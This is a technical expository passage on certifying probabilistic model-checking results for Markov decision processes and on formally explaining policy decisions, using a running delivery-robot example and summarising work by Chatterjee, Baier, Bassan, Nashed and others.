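For the probability of reaching a target set $T$, the certificate gives each state a number $x(s)$ between 0 and 1. The checker updates each number once, using the numbers of the states that may come next:

$$\mathcal{B}(x)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in T \\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The maximum gives the highest probability that any policy can achieve, and replacing it with a minimum gives the lowest. If $\mathcal{B}(x)(s) \le x(s)$ in every state, then every $x(s)$ is a valid upper bound on the true probability. This is because the true probabilities are the least fixed point of $\mathcal{B}$, meaning the smallest set of numbers that the update leaves unchanged, and by the Knaster–Tarski theorem the least fixed point is no greater than any $x$ that the update does not raise in any state.

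The reverse inequality, $x(s) \le \mathcal{B}(x)(s)$, is not enough to prove a lower bound if the model contains cycles. It only shows that $x$ lies below the greatest fixed point, which may be far above the true probabilities. Suppose that a stuck robot can either try to force its way or wait, which changes nothing. If a successful attempt to force its way counts as a delivery, its best chance of delivering from the stuck state is 0.5. A faulty solver could claim a lower bound of 1 for that state and still pass the test. Waiting leaves the robot in the same state, so the test compares the claimed value with itself, 1 ≤ 1, even though a robot that waits forever never delivers.

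To rule this out, Chatterjee and colleagues add a ranking function, which gives each state a second number $r(s)$ that limits how many steps away the target can be. Target states may have rank 0. Every other state must satisfy

$$r(s) \ge 1 + \min_{a \in A_x(s)}\ \min_{s'} r(s')$$

where $A_x(s)$ contains only the actions whose expected next value is at least $x(s)$, and $s'$ ranges over the states that action $a$ can lead to. Any state with a positive lower bound must have a finite rank. For the false claim of 1, waiting is the only action in $A_x(s)$, and it would require $r \ge 1 + r$, which no finite number satisfies. For the true value of 0.5, forcing a way through also belongs to $A_x(s)$. It can reach the target in one step, so a rank of 1 passes the test.

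Claims about expected rewards need similar care. Chatterjee and colleagues mainly consider rewards that are never negative, and they assign an infinite total to any run that never reaches the target, which suits costs such as time or energy. The robot's problem takes this form if its designer counts how far each result falls short of 10. The short route then costs 3 on average and the long route 4. With such rewards, false upper bounds can pass the simple test. If waiting is free, the claim that a stuck robot can finish at no cost passes because waiting leads back to a state with a claimed cost of 0. Checking ranks again reveals the error.

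Lower bounds have a different problem, since an infinite value can satisfy the equation even when the true cost is finite. Suppose each attempt a robot makes to get free has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The expected cost is 2, but infinity also fits, because it equals 1 plus half of infinity. The checker therefore accepts an infinite lower bound only if another ranking function shows that the run may never reach the target. Chatterjee and colleagues found this certificate "surprisingly involved", because the states from which the robot can avoid the target forever are not listed in advance.

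| Claim | Test in every state | Where ranks are also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability is at most $x$ | Update does not exceed $x$ | Nowhere |
| Lowest probability is at least $x$ | Update is at least $x$ | Where $x$ is positive, for every action |
| Highest probability is at least $x$ | Update is at least $x$ | Where $x$ is positive, for actions that support $x$ |
| Expected cost is at least $x$ | Update is at least $x$ | Where $x$ is infinite |
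| Highest expected cost is at most $x$ | Update does not exceed $x$ | Where $x$ is finite, for every action |
| Lowest expected cost is at most $x$ | Update does not exceed $x$ | Where $x$ is finite, for actions that support $x$ |

An upper and a lower certificate together enclose the true value in an interval.

### Who checks the checker?

A checker is also a program, but it's short enough to verify. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, that a claim is true if its certificate passes their tests. They then used Isabelle to generate an executable checker that calculates with exact fractions.

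Users still have to trust some of the software. They normally write a model in a compact language, which the model checker Storm expands into an explicit list of states and transitions. Nobody has verified this expansion or the steps that export the files and read them back in. If Storm dropped the transition from the short route to the stuck state, the checker would confirm a correct claim about the wrong model.

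Chatterjee and colleagues built certificate generation into Storm and compared two approaches. Policy iteration with exact fractions produces the certificate almost as a by-product, and all its certificates were valid. Interval iteration uses ordinary floating-point numbers, raising one set of values from 0 and lowering another from 1 until they nearly meet. The results may be accurate to many digits, but a rounding error in the last digit can break an inequality, and the standard version produced many invalid certificates. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up helped, as did mixing each new value with a fraction of the old one so that the values keep moving in one direction. The version that worked best overall used both changes.

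The tests covered 366 instances from a standard benchmark set and 71 further models, chosen because the standard set lacked difficult cycles. Chatterjee and colleagues report that one or both approaches solved and certified 396 of 447 instances, although the two sets as described add up to 437. Each run had 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as solving the problem without one when using exact policy iteration, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. Generation usually finished within a minute for models of up to 100,000 states and usually timed out above 10 million. The course-advising model of Khan, Poupart and Black has 117.4 million states, which would be well beyond this range if a program had to list every state.

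The verified checker needed a few seconds for models of up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to a million. It spent much of that time reading the files. Adding this check roughly doubled the total running time and caused some more instances to run out of time or memory. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the new code before the experiments began.

### Witnesses

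A certificate that lists numbers for a million states can settle whether a claim is true, but a reader can learn little from it about why. A witness is a policy, or a small part of the model, that is enough to establish the claim. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Christel Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) show how to obtain both kinds of witness from a certificate.

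Suppose the claim is that the robot delivers by the short route with a probability of at least 0.85. The junction and the delivered state are enough to prove it, because the robot goes directly from one to the other with probability 0.9, so the stuck state can be left out. In general, a witnessing subsystem keeps some of the states and redirects every transition that leaves them to a dead end. If the claim still holds, it also holds in the full model, because restoring the missing states can't lower the probability of success. Khan and colleagues use a similar rule when they give every omitted outcome the lowest possible reward. This method works only for lower bounds. It can't show that the robot gets stuck at most one time in ten, because the missing part may contain other ways of getting stuck.

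The 2024 paper mainly covers claims with several objectives, such as reaching a goal with a probability of at least 0.9 while keeping the probability of an error at or below 0.2. A certificate that some policy meets all the objectives lists the expected number of times, $y(s,a)$, that each action $a$ is used in each state $s$. The checker uses these numbers to confirm that the robot does not leave any state more often than it enters or starts there, and that it ends in each target often enough.

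Suppose the robot must have at least a 0.96 probability of delivering, and at least a 0.3 probability of delivering by the short route without getting stuck. Always taking the long route fails the second requirement. Always taking the short route fails the first, because even a robot that forces its way when stuck delivers only 95% of the time. The certificate could assign 0.6 uses to the long route, 0.4 to the short route and 0.04 to calling for help. The robot then delivers with probability $0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96$, and the 0.36 from the short route meets the second requirement. Dividing each action's uses by the total for its state gives the policy, so this robot chooses the short route at random with probability 0.4. The certificate justifies that probability, but it doesn't explain why the robot took the short route on a particular day.

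A solver also needs evidence when the answer is no. Here Baier and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a theorem of linear algebra by which a system of linear inequalities either has a solution or has a second system, solvable in its place, that proves there is none. Suppose the first requirement rises to 0.99. The certificate can weight the probability of delivery by 18 and the probability of a smooth delivery by the short route by 1. A robot that takes the short route with probability $p$ and forces its way when stuck scores

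$$18(1 - 0.05p) + 0.9p = 18$$

for every $p$, and a robot that calls for help scores no more. The requirements demand a score of at least $18 \times 0.99 + 0.3 = 18.12$, so no policy meets both of them. The weights show the operator that the two requirements conflict.

Baier and colleagues tested their program on models of network protocols, sensor networks and similar systems, with 184 to 14,727 states. Solving the linear inequalities took less than two seconds on average for every model, although preparing them took up to 72 seconds. Storm answered most of the same queries in under a tenth of a second, but without producing certificates.

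Finding the smallest witness was much harder, and many searches hit the five-minute limit. The witnesses varied in size. For a protocol that assigns network addresses, 29 of 12,881 states were enough to prove that every policy meets at least one of two requirements. For the largest model, the smallest witness found for the existence of a suitable policy had about 89 of 14,727 states, but the search timed out before ruling out a smaller one. For the dining philosophers, a classic problem about sharing resources, the witnesses for claims about every policy contained the whole model, so some claims seem to have no short explanation of this kind.

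Other requirements concern behaviour that never ends, such as returning to a charging station again and again. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) extend the method to these requirements in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective $\omega$-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. Their program identifies the end components, which are groups of connected states that a policy can stay in forever, and determines which requirements each group can satisfy. To prove that a group is connected, the certificate assigns two numbers to each state in the group. One falls at each step along a path to a chosen state, and the other rises at each step along a path from that chosen state. A ranking function then shows that no group is part of a larger one. The inequalities from the earlier paper can certify the only remaining part, which is the probability of ending up in the right group.

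Proving that a group fails to meet several requirements together is harder, because the certificates can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable group exists is NP-complete, so there can't always be a short proof that none exists unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Certifying the groups took less than 25% extra time for about 88% of 167 benchmark models. Certifying complete queries took up to twice as long as solving them in many of the 165 cases, but considerably longer in a few. For simple reachability, the fixed point certificates were faster to produce, although they can handle only one objective. Finding minimal witnesses was again slow. On a protocol with just 128 states, the general method found the smallest witness within ten minutes for 3 of 12 properties. A specialised method for models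 without choices of action found it for 9, because it tracks the property with a smaller automaton.

### Continuous states and neural policies

All these certificates give a number to every state, which is impossible if the state includes a position or a speed. A supermartingale certificate replaces the list with a function $V$ that assigns a number to each point. Suppose the policy must keep the system out of an unsafe region. The function has to satisfy three conditions:

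$$V(x) \ge 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad V(x) \ge 1 \text{ if } x \text{ is unsafe}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x] \le V(x) \text{ otherwise}$$

where $x'$ is the next state under the policy. The last condition makes $V$ a supermartingale, a quantity that is not expected to rise. The probability of ever entering the unsafe region is then at most $V(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. One can think of $V$ as a gambler's money in a game that is never favourable. A gambler who starts with 0.1 and can't go into debt will reach 1 with a probability of at most 0.1. The condition has the same form as $\mathcal{B}(x) \le x$ for finite models, and Chatterjee and colleagues note that supermartingales follow similar principles to their own certificates.

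Suppose the delivery robot is 5 centimetres off the centre of a corridor and will hit a wall if it drifts 50 centimetres off centre. At each step, its steering policy multiplies the error $e$, in centimetres, by 0.5 or 1.2 with equal probability. Let $V(e) = e/50$. The expected error after a step is $0.85e$, so $V$ is expected to fall, and the probability of ever hitting the wall is at most $5/50 = 0.1$.

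Another function may give a tighter bound. The square of the error also falls on average, to 0.845 times its previous value, so $V(e) = (e/50)^2$ is valid and lowers the bound to 0.01. The cube falls to about 0.93 times its previous value and gives a bound of 0.001. The fourth power rises to about 1.07 times its previous value, so it gives no bound. All three valid certificates describe the same policy, so a weak bound may reflect the choice of certificate more than any danger in the policy.

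To prove that the robot will reach a goal, the certificate must fall on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the robot gets there. Suppose the goal is an error below 1 centimetre and there is no wall. The error can serve as the certificate because it falls by at least 0.15 centimetres per step on average while it is 1 centimetre or more. Starting from an error of 5 centimetres, the robot therefore reaches the goal with probability 1, in an average of at most $5/0.15$, or about 33, steps.

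Researchers usually can't guess a suitable function for a neural policy, so they train a second neural network to serve as $V$. A network that meets the conditions at a million sample points may still violate them between those points. A verifier therefore divides the state space into cells and bounds the outputs of both networks within each cell. If a cell fails the test, the verifier can divide it further or add a point from it to the training set. With 100 intervals per dimension, a two-dimensional problem has 10,000 cells and a five-dimensional one has 10 billion.

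*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports a limit of five dimensions for its method. A vehicle's position, heading, speed and steering angle already take up five, leaving none for anything else on the road. The method applies to systems that change continuously under random disturbances, and it builds the certificate's conditions into the training so that they hold over the entire region. The main comparison is with a 2025 method that first trains a certificate and then verifies it by dividing up the space. On systems with three to five dimensions in which the noise grows with the state, the new method found certificates and the older one did not. The new method also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems, one of them chaotic even without noise. The five-dimension limit applies to this method on its own test problems, and other methods and systems may allow more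 or fewer dimensions.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Baier and colleagues, 2025) also gives certificates for continuous systems, covering requirements on behaviour that never ends. It reports that these certificates are sound but incomplete. Anything they prove is true, but some true claims have no certificate of this type. A failed search therefore does not show that the policy is unsafe. If the search succeeds, the certificate covers every state in the region before the policy runs, whereas a shield blocks unsafe actions as they arise.

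### When no short certificate can exist

A certificate for a finite MDP has at least one number per state, so it is practical only if someone can list the states. Designers usually describe a large model by its variables instead. Ten coins, with one action to toss each, take a few lines to describe, but the full model has 1,024 states and a table of more than 10 million transition probabilities. Liberatore (2004) proves in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* that, for models with such compact descriptions and a limited number of steps, even deciding whether a given action is optimal in a given state is NP-hard. A fast general method for deciding this would also give a fast method for every problem in NP.

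His proof turns a logic puzzle into a choice of action. The agent receives a random logical formula over $n$ true-or-false variables. It must then declare the formula satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values makes it true, or unsatisfiable. After that, each variable gets a random value. Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 1 if the random assignment makes the formula false, and $2^{n+1}$ if it makes the formula true. There are $2^n$ assignments, so if even one of them works, "satisfiable" earns more than 2 on average. If none works, it earns 1. The best action is therefore to declare the truth, and anyone who can always identify that action can solve the satisfiability problem, for which no fast general method is known.

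In this model, some optimal actions are much easier to justify than others. When the agent correctly declares the formula satisfiable, one assignment that makes it true is a short certificate. A certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable has to rule out every assignment, and unless NP equals coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate.

Preparing the answers in advance does not help either. The model in the proof depends only on the number of variables, and the particular formula appears only once the agent is running. Liberatore uses this to show that no method can always store the optimal actions compactly and look them up quickly, unless NP is contained in a class called P/poly. (Both limits are polynomial in the size of the model's description and the number of steps.) Most complexity theorists consider that containment unlikely because it would collapse a hierarchy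 of complexity classes. Even for a compact policy, deciding whether its expected reward exceeds a given number is complete for PP, a class of counting problems that includes all of NP. These are worst-case results, and many practical models have a structure that makes these problems easier.

When the agent can't see the state and there is no limit on the number of steps, no general algorithm can decide whether any policy in a POMDP reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. Liberatore cites a 1999 result by Madani, Hanks and Condon that finding an optimal policy can be undecidable. If a policy does exceed the threshold, there is always a finite proof, because some plan with a limited number of steps already exceeds it, and a checker can calculate that plan's probability. If every true claim that no policy exceeds the threshold also had a certificate that some fixed program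 could check, a computer could search for both kinds of proof at once. One search would always succeed, which would make the question decidable. So for any such checker, there are models in which no policy exceeds the threshold and no certificate can prove it. A claim that a policy is optimal includes a claim of this form, that no other policy does better.

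## Which facts about the situation forced or caused the action?

A proof that an action is optimal depends on the rewards and on what the agent will do next. Often a person only wants to know which of the policy's inputs led it to select the action, whether or not the choice was good. An explanation can identify facts that were enough to force the action, or facts that made a difference to it. These can differ because a set of facts that was enough to force the action may leave out one of its causes.

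Suppose the delivery robot's policy at the junction is a rule with three yes-or-no inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: the battery is low, the load is light, the floor is dry. The robot takes the short route if

$$2 \times \text{low battery} + \text{light load} + \text{dry floor} \ge 2$$

and the long route otherwise.

### Facts that force the action

An abductive explanation is a set of input features that forces the action: as long as these features keep their actual values, the policy selects the same action whatever values the others take. It is a sufficient explanation for the claim that the policy selects this action. If the policy $N$ maps the actual input $v$ to the action $c$, a set of features $E$ is an abductive explanation when

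$$\forall x:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow N(x) = c.$$

Suppose the battery is low, the load heavy and the floor dry, which is the state (1, 0, 1). The low battery alone brings the total to 2, so it is enough. The load and the floor together are not enough, because with a good battery the total would be 1.

A contrastive explanation is a set of features such that changing only their values can change the action. In (1, 0, 1), the battery alone is a contrastive explanation.

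If the load is also light, the state is (1, 1, 1) and there are two abductive explanations, the low battery alone and the light load together with the dry floor. Both are minimal, meaning that neither would still be sufficient if any fact were removed. Only the first is also minimum, meaning that no other explanation has fewer facts. Changing the battery alone no longer changes the action, because the total would still be 2. The minimal contrastive explanations are now the battery with the load, and the battery with the floor.

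Every abductive explanation must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Otherwise all the features in some contrastive explanation would be free to vary, and that could change the action. The minimal sets that meet this requirement are exactly the minimal abductive explanations, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. In the example, the only minimal sets that include a member of both {battery, load} and {battery, floor} are {battery} and {load, floor}.

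To find a minimal explanation, a program can start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time. Each time, a verifier searches for an input that agrees with the remaining fixed features but leads to a different action. The feature stays free only if no such input exists. This takes one search per feature, but the result depends on the order. In (1, 1, 1), the explanation is the load and the floor if the program tries to free the battery first, but the battery alone if it tries the battery last. An operator who doesn't want to mention the battery could choose the order that leaves it out, and the explanation would still pass every check. A reader can guard against this by asking for all the minimal explanations, although a large network may have too many to list.

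### Explaining a sequence of decisions

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extend abductive explanations to a run of $k$ decisions. An explanation is now a list of feature sets $(E_1, \dots, E_k)$, one for each step. Let $s_t$ be the actual state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action taken there. The list is an explanation if, for every sequence of states $x_1, \dots, x_k$ that the system can pass through under the policy,

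$$\big(x_t \text{ agrees with } s_t \text{ on } E_t \text{ for every } t\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(N(x_t) = a_t \text{ for every } t\big).$$

A relation $T$ lists the next states that can follow each state and action, and so determines which sequences are possible. It contains no probabilities, so a transition that happens once in a million runs is listed the same way as one that happens every time.

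Suppose the robot passes two junctions in the state (1, 0, 1) and takes the short route at both. There is no charger between them, so a battery that is low at the first junction is still low at the second. The low battery at the first junction forces both decisions, so the explanation doesn't need any facts about the second. A program that explained each junction separately would list the battery twice.

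Bassan and colleagues check a candidate explanation by unrolling the network. They join $k$ copies of it into one large network, add $T$ as constraints between the copies, and fix the features in the explanation. A verifier then searches for an assignment of the remaining features that changes at least one action. If no such assignment exists, the explanation is proved. Because verifying a neural network is NP-complete, making the network $k$ times larger may increase the running time exponentially.

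They compare four ways to search:

- The one-shot method unrolls all the steps and treats the result as a single decision.
- The independent method explains each step separately and joins the results, ignoring $T$. The explanation is valid but may contain facts that it doesn't need.
- The incremental method shortens the explanation for the first step, then the second, and so on. The facts already chosen guarantee the earlier actions, so each query needs only one copy of the network, along with the transitions up to that step.
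- The reverse method looks for contrastive explanations. They are often small and easy to find, because neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes in their inputs. A separate solver then finds the smallest set of features that includes a member of each.

The reverse method must check that each contrastive explanation could arise. A good battery at the second junction would send the robot the long way, but the battery can only be good there if it was good at the first junction. The program therefore works backwards from each change it finds. Some changes are possible on their own, and others need further changes at earlier steps. The program discards changes that cannot happen.

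### Run times and sizes

Bassan and colleagues tested two navigation problems. In GridWorld, a network with eight inputs and two layers of eight neurons moves an agent on a 10 by 10 grid. TurtleBot is a real robot platform, and its network has nine inputs, seven of which are distance readings from a laser scanner, and two layers of 32 neurons. They recorded 100 runs on each problem and explained every run up to each of its steps, for a total of 931 GridWorld and 647 TurtleBot cases. They allowed three hours per step. The table gives average times and sizes, where size is the number of facts in the explanation.

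| Goal | Method | GridWorld: time, size, solved | TurtleBot: time, size, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | One-shot | 304 s, 33, 98% | 1,084 s, 6, 91.2% |
| Minimal | Independent | 1 s, 34, 99.9% | 1 s, 24, 100% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 s, 18, 99.7% | 764 s, 6, 97.1% |
| Minimum | One-shot | 405 s, 14, 29.8% | 2,228 s, 6, 27.1% |
| Minimum | Independent | 4 s, 35, 98.3% | 77 s, 17, 100% |
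| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 s, 7, 17.9% | 637 s, 6, 28.8% |
| Minimum | Reverse | 39 s, 7, 99.7% | 267 s, 5, 96.8% |

The averages cover only the cases that finished, which makes the methods that often ran out of time look better than they were. Even so, the reverse method solved nearly every case and found the shortest explanations. The independent method was faster, but its explanations were three to five times as long.

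One GridWorld run took eight steps, during which the agent received 64 inputs. Five of those inputs were enough to force the entire path: some of the location inputs at the start and one sensor input at the sixth step.

Bassan and colleagues also tested LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature-attribution methods, by having each select as many features as the smallest proven explanation contained. For single decisions, the selected features were sufficient in 15% of cases for LIME and 2% for SHAP on GridWorld, and in 20% and 23% on TurtleBot. For two or more steps, neither method exceeded about 2%. The test is demanding, because a selection of the minimum size fails if even one feature is wrong, and neither method is guaranteed to find a sufficient set. But people read high attribution scores as the reasons for a decision, and these results suggest that the highest-scoring features usually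 don't force it.

### Inputs that cannot occur

By definition, an abductive explanation must hold for every combination of inputs, including combinations that never arise. Suppose the robot has a good battery, a light load and a dry floor. The rule needs both the light load and the dry floor to reach a total of 2, so the explanation contains those two facts. But if the robot carries light parcels only indoors, where the floor is always dry, the light load is enough in every situation it can meet. A program given this constraint can return the shorter explanation, which is reliable only if the indoor floor really is always dry. Spilled water would make it false.

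Transition constraints carry the same risk over several steps. The explanation may be wrong if $T$ leaves out a transition that can happen, whereas including transitions that can't happen keeps it valid but may make it longer than necessary. For TurtleBot, Bassan and colleagues considered only runs in which the robot turned at every step except perhaps the last. Each 30-degree turn then shifts the distance readings by one sensor, so the constraints are exact, though a real robot's turns and readings would be less precise.

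Researchers also often limit the inputs to those close to the actual one. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines minimal sufficient explanations in which the features outside the explanation may vary only within a given radius. These explanations tend to be shorter, but their guarantees cover fewer inputs. Suppose the robot's battery is at 10% and counts as low below 20%. If the charge may vary by at most five percentage points, the battery stays low, and the program does not have to fix any fact. The empty explanation is correct because no change that small affects the action, but it does not mean that the battery was irrelevant.

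### Larger networks

The networks that control GridWorld and TurtleBot are tiny, and exact verifiers soon become impractical as networks grow. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact verifier with one that encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its inputs. Graphics processors can calculate these bounds quickly. Any proof from the bounds that the output can't change is correct, but the bounds may be too loose to prove this in every case where it is true.

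The bounds have a further advantage. An ordinary verifier only answers whether a counterexample exists, which is not enough for freeing several features at once. In the state (1, 1, 1), the robot's action stays the same if only the battery varies, and it stays the same if only the load varies, but it may change if both vary together. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore add up the worst effects of all the features they want to free. If $c$ is the chosen output and $A$ is the set of features to free, the test is

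$$\max_{i \ne c}\Big(b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{i,j}\Big) \le 0,$$

where $b_i$ is an upper limit on how far output $i$ leads the chosen output at the actual input, and $c_{i,j}$ is the most that feature $j$ could add to that lead. For the robot's rule, the long route starts at −2, and a good battery would add 2, a heavy load 1 and a wet floor 1. Freeing the load and the floor together gives 0, which passes. Freeing the battery and the load gives 1, which fails. Finding the largest set that passes is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit.

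With this method, Boumazouza and colleagues produced explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small colour photographs. They describe this as a first for formal explanations of this kind. Because the bounds are conservative, an explanation may still contain unnecessary features. They measure how many features could be unnecessary by searching for inputs that show a feature is needed, and they can also run an exact verifier on the remaining features. Their classifiers make single decisions, so explaining a policy network of similar size that acts over many steps would take additional computation for unrolling.

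### When a fact counts as a cause

The simple test of a cause, whether changing the fact would have changed the action, fails when another fact would have forced the same action. In the first section's example, the curfew and the low battery each ruled out the long route on its own, so by this test neither caused the robot to take the short one.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this problem by allowing other facts to change as well, under strict conditions. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, use their definition for automated policies. Let $X$ be a set of variables with actual values $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the event to explain, such as the robot taking the short route. $X = x$ is a weak cause of $\varphi$ if two conditions hold:

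1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in the actual situation.
2. There is a set $W$ of other variables, with values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$ for $X$, such that
   - (a) $\varphi$ is false if $X = x'$ and $W = w$, and
   - (b) $\varphi$ stays true if $X = x$ and any part of $W$ takes its values from $w$, while the other variables have their actual values.

The changes to $W$ form a contingency, a hypothetical situation in which the outcome depends on $X$. Condition (b) prevents the contingency from changing the outcome by itself. A weak cause is an actual cause if no smaller part of it is also a weak cause.

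To show that the curfew was a cause, let $W$ be the battery and suppose it was charged. With the curfew, the robot still takes the short route, so (b) holds. Without the curfew, the long route becomes available and the robot takes it, so (a) holds. The same reasoning, with the curfew and the battery swapped, shows that the low battery was also a cause.

Hana Chockler and Halpern add a measure of how much each cause contributed. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

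$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|},$$

where $|W|$ is the number of variables that have to change in the smallest suitable contingency. A fact that makes the difference by itself has a responsibility of 1. The curfew and the battery each have 1/2. The same measure can divide responsibility among several agents, with their actions as the variables.

Halpern and Pearl's revision of their definition changes the result for the three-input rule. Originally, condition (b) required $\varphi$ to stay true only when all of $W$ changed. The revised condition also requires it to stay true when any part of $W$ changes. In the state (1, 0, 1), the original definition made the dry floor a cause with a responsibility of 1/3, because under the contingency of a good battery and a light load, the dry floor would decide the route. The total is 2 with it and 1 without it. But if only the battery changes, the total is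 already 1 and the robot takes the long route even though the floor is dry. The updated definition therefore rejects the contingency, and the dry floor is not a cause. That seems the better answer, because the dry floor neither forced the route nor was in a position to force it.

### How causes relate to sufficient explanations

For a rule like this one, with yes-or-no inputs that can vary independently, every fact in a minimal contrastive explanation is a cause under the updated definition. The contingency is the other facts in the explanation. Changing all the facts in the explanation together changes the action, so (a) holds. Changing only some of them doesn't, because the explanation is minimal, so (b) holds as well. The fact's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal contrastive explanation that contains it.

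| State | Minimal sufficient explanations | Causes (updated definition) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | Battery | Battery | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Battery, or load with floor | Battery, load, floor | 1/2 each |

Conversely, for such rules, every single-fact cause belongs to some minimal contrastive explanation, and therefore to some minimal sufficient one. The two methods identify the same relevant facts, provided the program lists all the minimal explanations. A program that stops after the first may report only the battery in (1, 1, 1), omitting the load and the floor, which were also causes.

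Sufficient explanations and causes give different guarantees. The low battery is a sufficient explanation, so an inspector who knows about it can conclude that the robot took the short route, whatever the other facts were. The dry floor was a cause, but knowing about it doesn't guarantee the short route, because the robot takes the long route when the floor is dry, the battery is good and the load is heavy. Causes are more useful to someone who wants to know what could have made the robot act differently.

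### Causes inside the computation of a policy

So far the policy has been a fixed rule, but when an agent finds its policy by solving an MDP, a reward or a probability in the MDP can also be a cause of the action. Nashed and colleagues build on *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* and represent the computation that solves the MDP as a structural causal model. The event to explain is that the policy selects action $a$ in state $s$ rather than some alternative $a'$.

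Two models can be used to find the causes of an action in a Markov decision process (MDP). In the first, the variables are the features of the current state. These determine the state, which determines the action under a fixed policy. In the second, the variables are the transition probabilities, the rewards, the state values and the policy's choices, and the equations are those an MDP solver uses. The Bellman equation gives each state's value, and the policy selects the action with the highest value. The discount factor is held fixed, so it can't be a cause.

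The second model is a chain of layers. Rewards and probabilities several steps ahead determine the values of later states, which determine the values of earlier states, and the earliest values determine the action. Causes in the computation therefore run backwards in time, from possible futures to the present choice. An algorithm that identifies causes starts from the action and works through the layers one at a time.

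The delivery robot makes at most two decisions, so its MDP can be represented exactly. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Number in the model | Actual value | The robot takes the long route if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for delivering by the short route | 10 | Below about 8.9 |
| Reward for the long route | 6 | Above 7 |
| Cost of calling for help | 20 | Above 30 |
| Probability of delivering by the short route | 0.9 | Below about 0.87 |
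| Loss if it fails to force its way through | 100 | Never |

The first four numbers are each a cause of the robot's choice of the short route, with a responsibility of 1. Changing the last number alone would not alter the choice. If the loss were greater, the robot would call for help as it does now. If the loss were smaller, getting stuck might be less bad, which would only favour the short route.

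These results depend on the range each number is allowed to vary over. If the modeller lets the cost of help vary only between 10 and 25, that cost can't change the action on its own, because the short route is still worth 6.5 when help costs 25. Nashed and colleagues also have to restrict rewards and probabilities to a finite list of values, and a coarse list may omit the value that would change the action. A report that some reward "was not a cause" therefore means little unless it also gives the range and the list.

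The method is exact for problems with a fixed number of steps, apart from this division into values. For problems without such a limit, Nashed and colleagues cut off the future after a chosen number of steps and remove some of the causal links, so the result is approximate. A policy stored only as a neural network doesn't expose its rewards or probabilities, which leaves only the features of the state as possible causes. These models can explain why the policy selected an action, but not why an action with an uncertain outcome turned out as it did. A claim about how another action would have turned out needs the causal models of outcomes introduced in the first section.

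A small test case shows how the method can reveal a mistake in the reward. A robot moves on a grid with four possible goals and may stop for repairs before it breaks down. When the reward for a repair was −1, the rewards of the first and third goals were causes of the robot's decision to turn left. When the repair reward was 2, only the third goal's reward was a cause. The robot planned to collect the repair reward again and again, so the rewards of the first and fourth goals no longer had any influence. A designer who expected the first goal to matter would see that something was wrong.

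### What MeanRESP computes

The degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest contingency, so in the state (1, 1, 1) the battery, the load and the floor get the same score, even though the battery would be decisive in more situations than the others. Nashed and colleagues propose an algorithm called MeanRESP that accounts for this by averaging over contingencies.

For a candidate cause $X$, the program goes through every contingency of a given size $\beta$, meaning every choice of $\beta$ other variables and every value they can take. It discards any contingency that fails condition (b) and, for the rest, counts the alternative values of $X$ that change the action. If $t_\beta$ is the total number of contingencies of that size, the score is

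$$\rho_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{1+\beta} \times \frac{\text{number of changes found}}{t_\beta}.$$

In (1, 1, 1), no single change alters the route, so the smallest useful size is 1. The battery has four contingencies, because the load can be light or heavy and the floor dry or wet. It is decisive in two, heavy load with a dry floor and light load with a wet floor, so its score is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac24 = \tfrac14$. The load is decisive only if the battery is good, so it scores $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$, and the floor scores the same.

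The score is above zero exactly when $X$ is a weak cause. Its magnitude is harder to interpret because there are several reasonable ways to calculate it. The program can stop at the smallest useful contingency or add up the scores for contingencies of all sizes, and in either case it can divide by the number of values that $X$ can take. Nashed and colleagues see no first-principles reason to prefer any of these.

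Going through every contingency takes too long for all but small problems, since their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Monte Carlo MeanRESP examines a random sample instead. It never reports a false cause, because each contingency that it counts is itself a proof that the definition holds. It can miss a cause. After $n$ samples, the expected probability of this is at most

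$$(1-\rho)^n$$

where $\rho$ is the true score. If the true score is 1/8, as it is for the load, 20 samples leave at most a 7% chance of missing it.

Estimating the score accurately takes longer. With $k$ other variables, Nashed and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat\rho$ satisfies

$$P\big(|\hat\rho - \rho| \ge \sqrt{\epsilon\rho}\,\big) \le 2e^{-\epsilon n/3k}.$$

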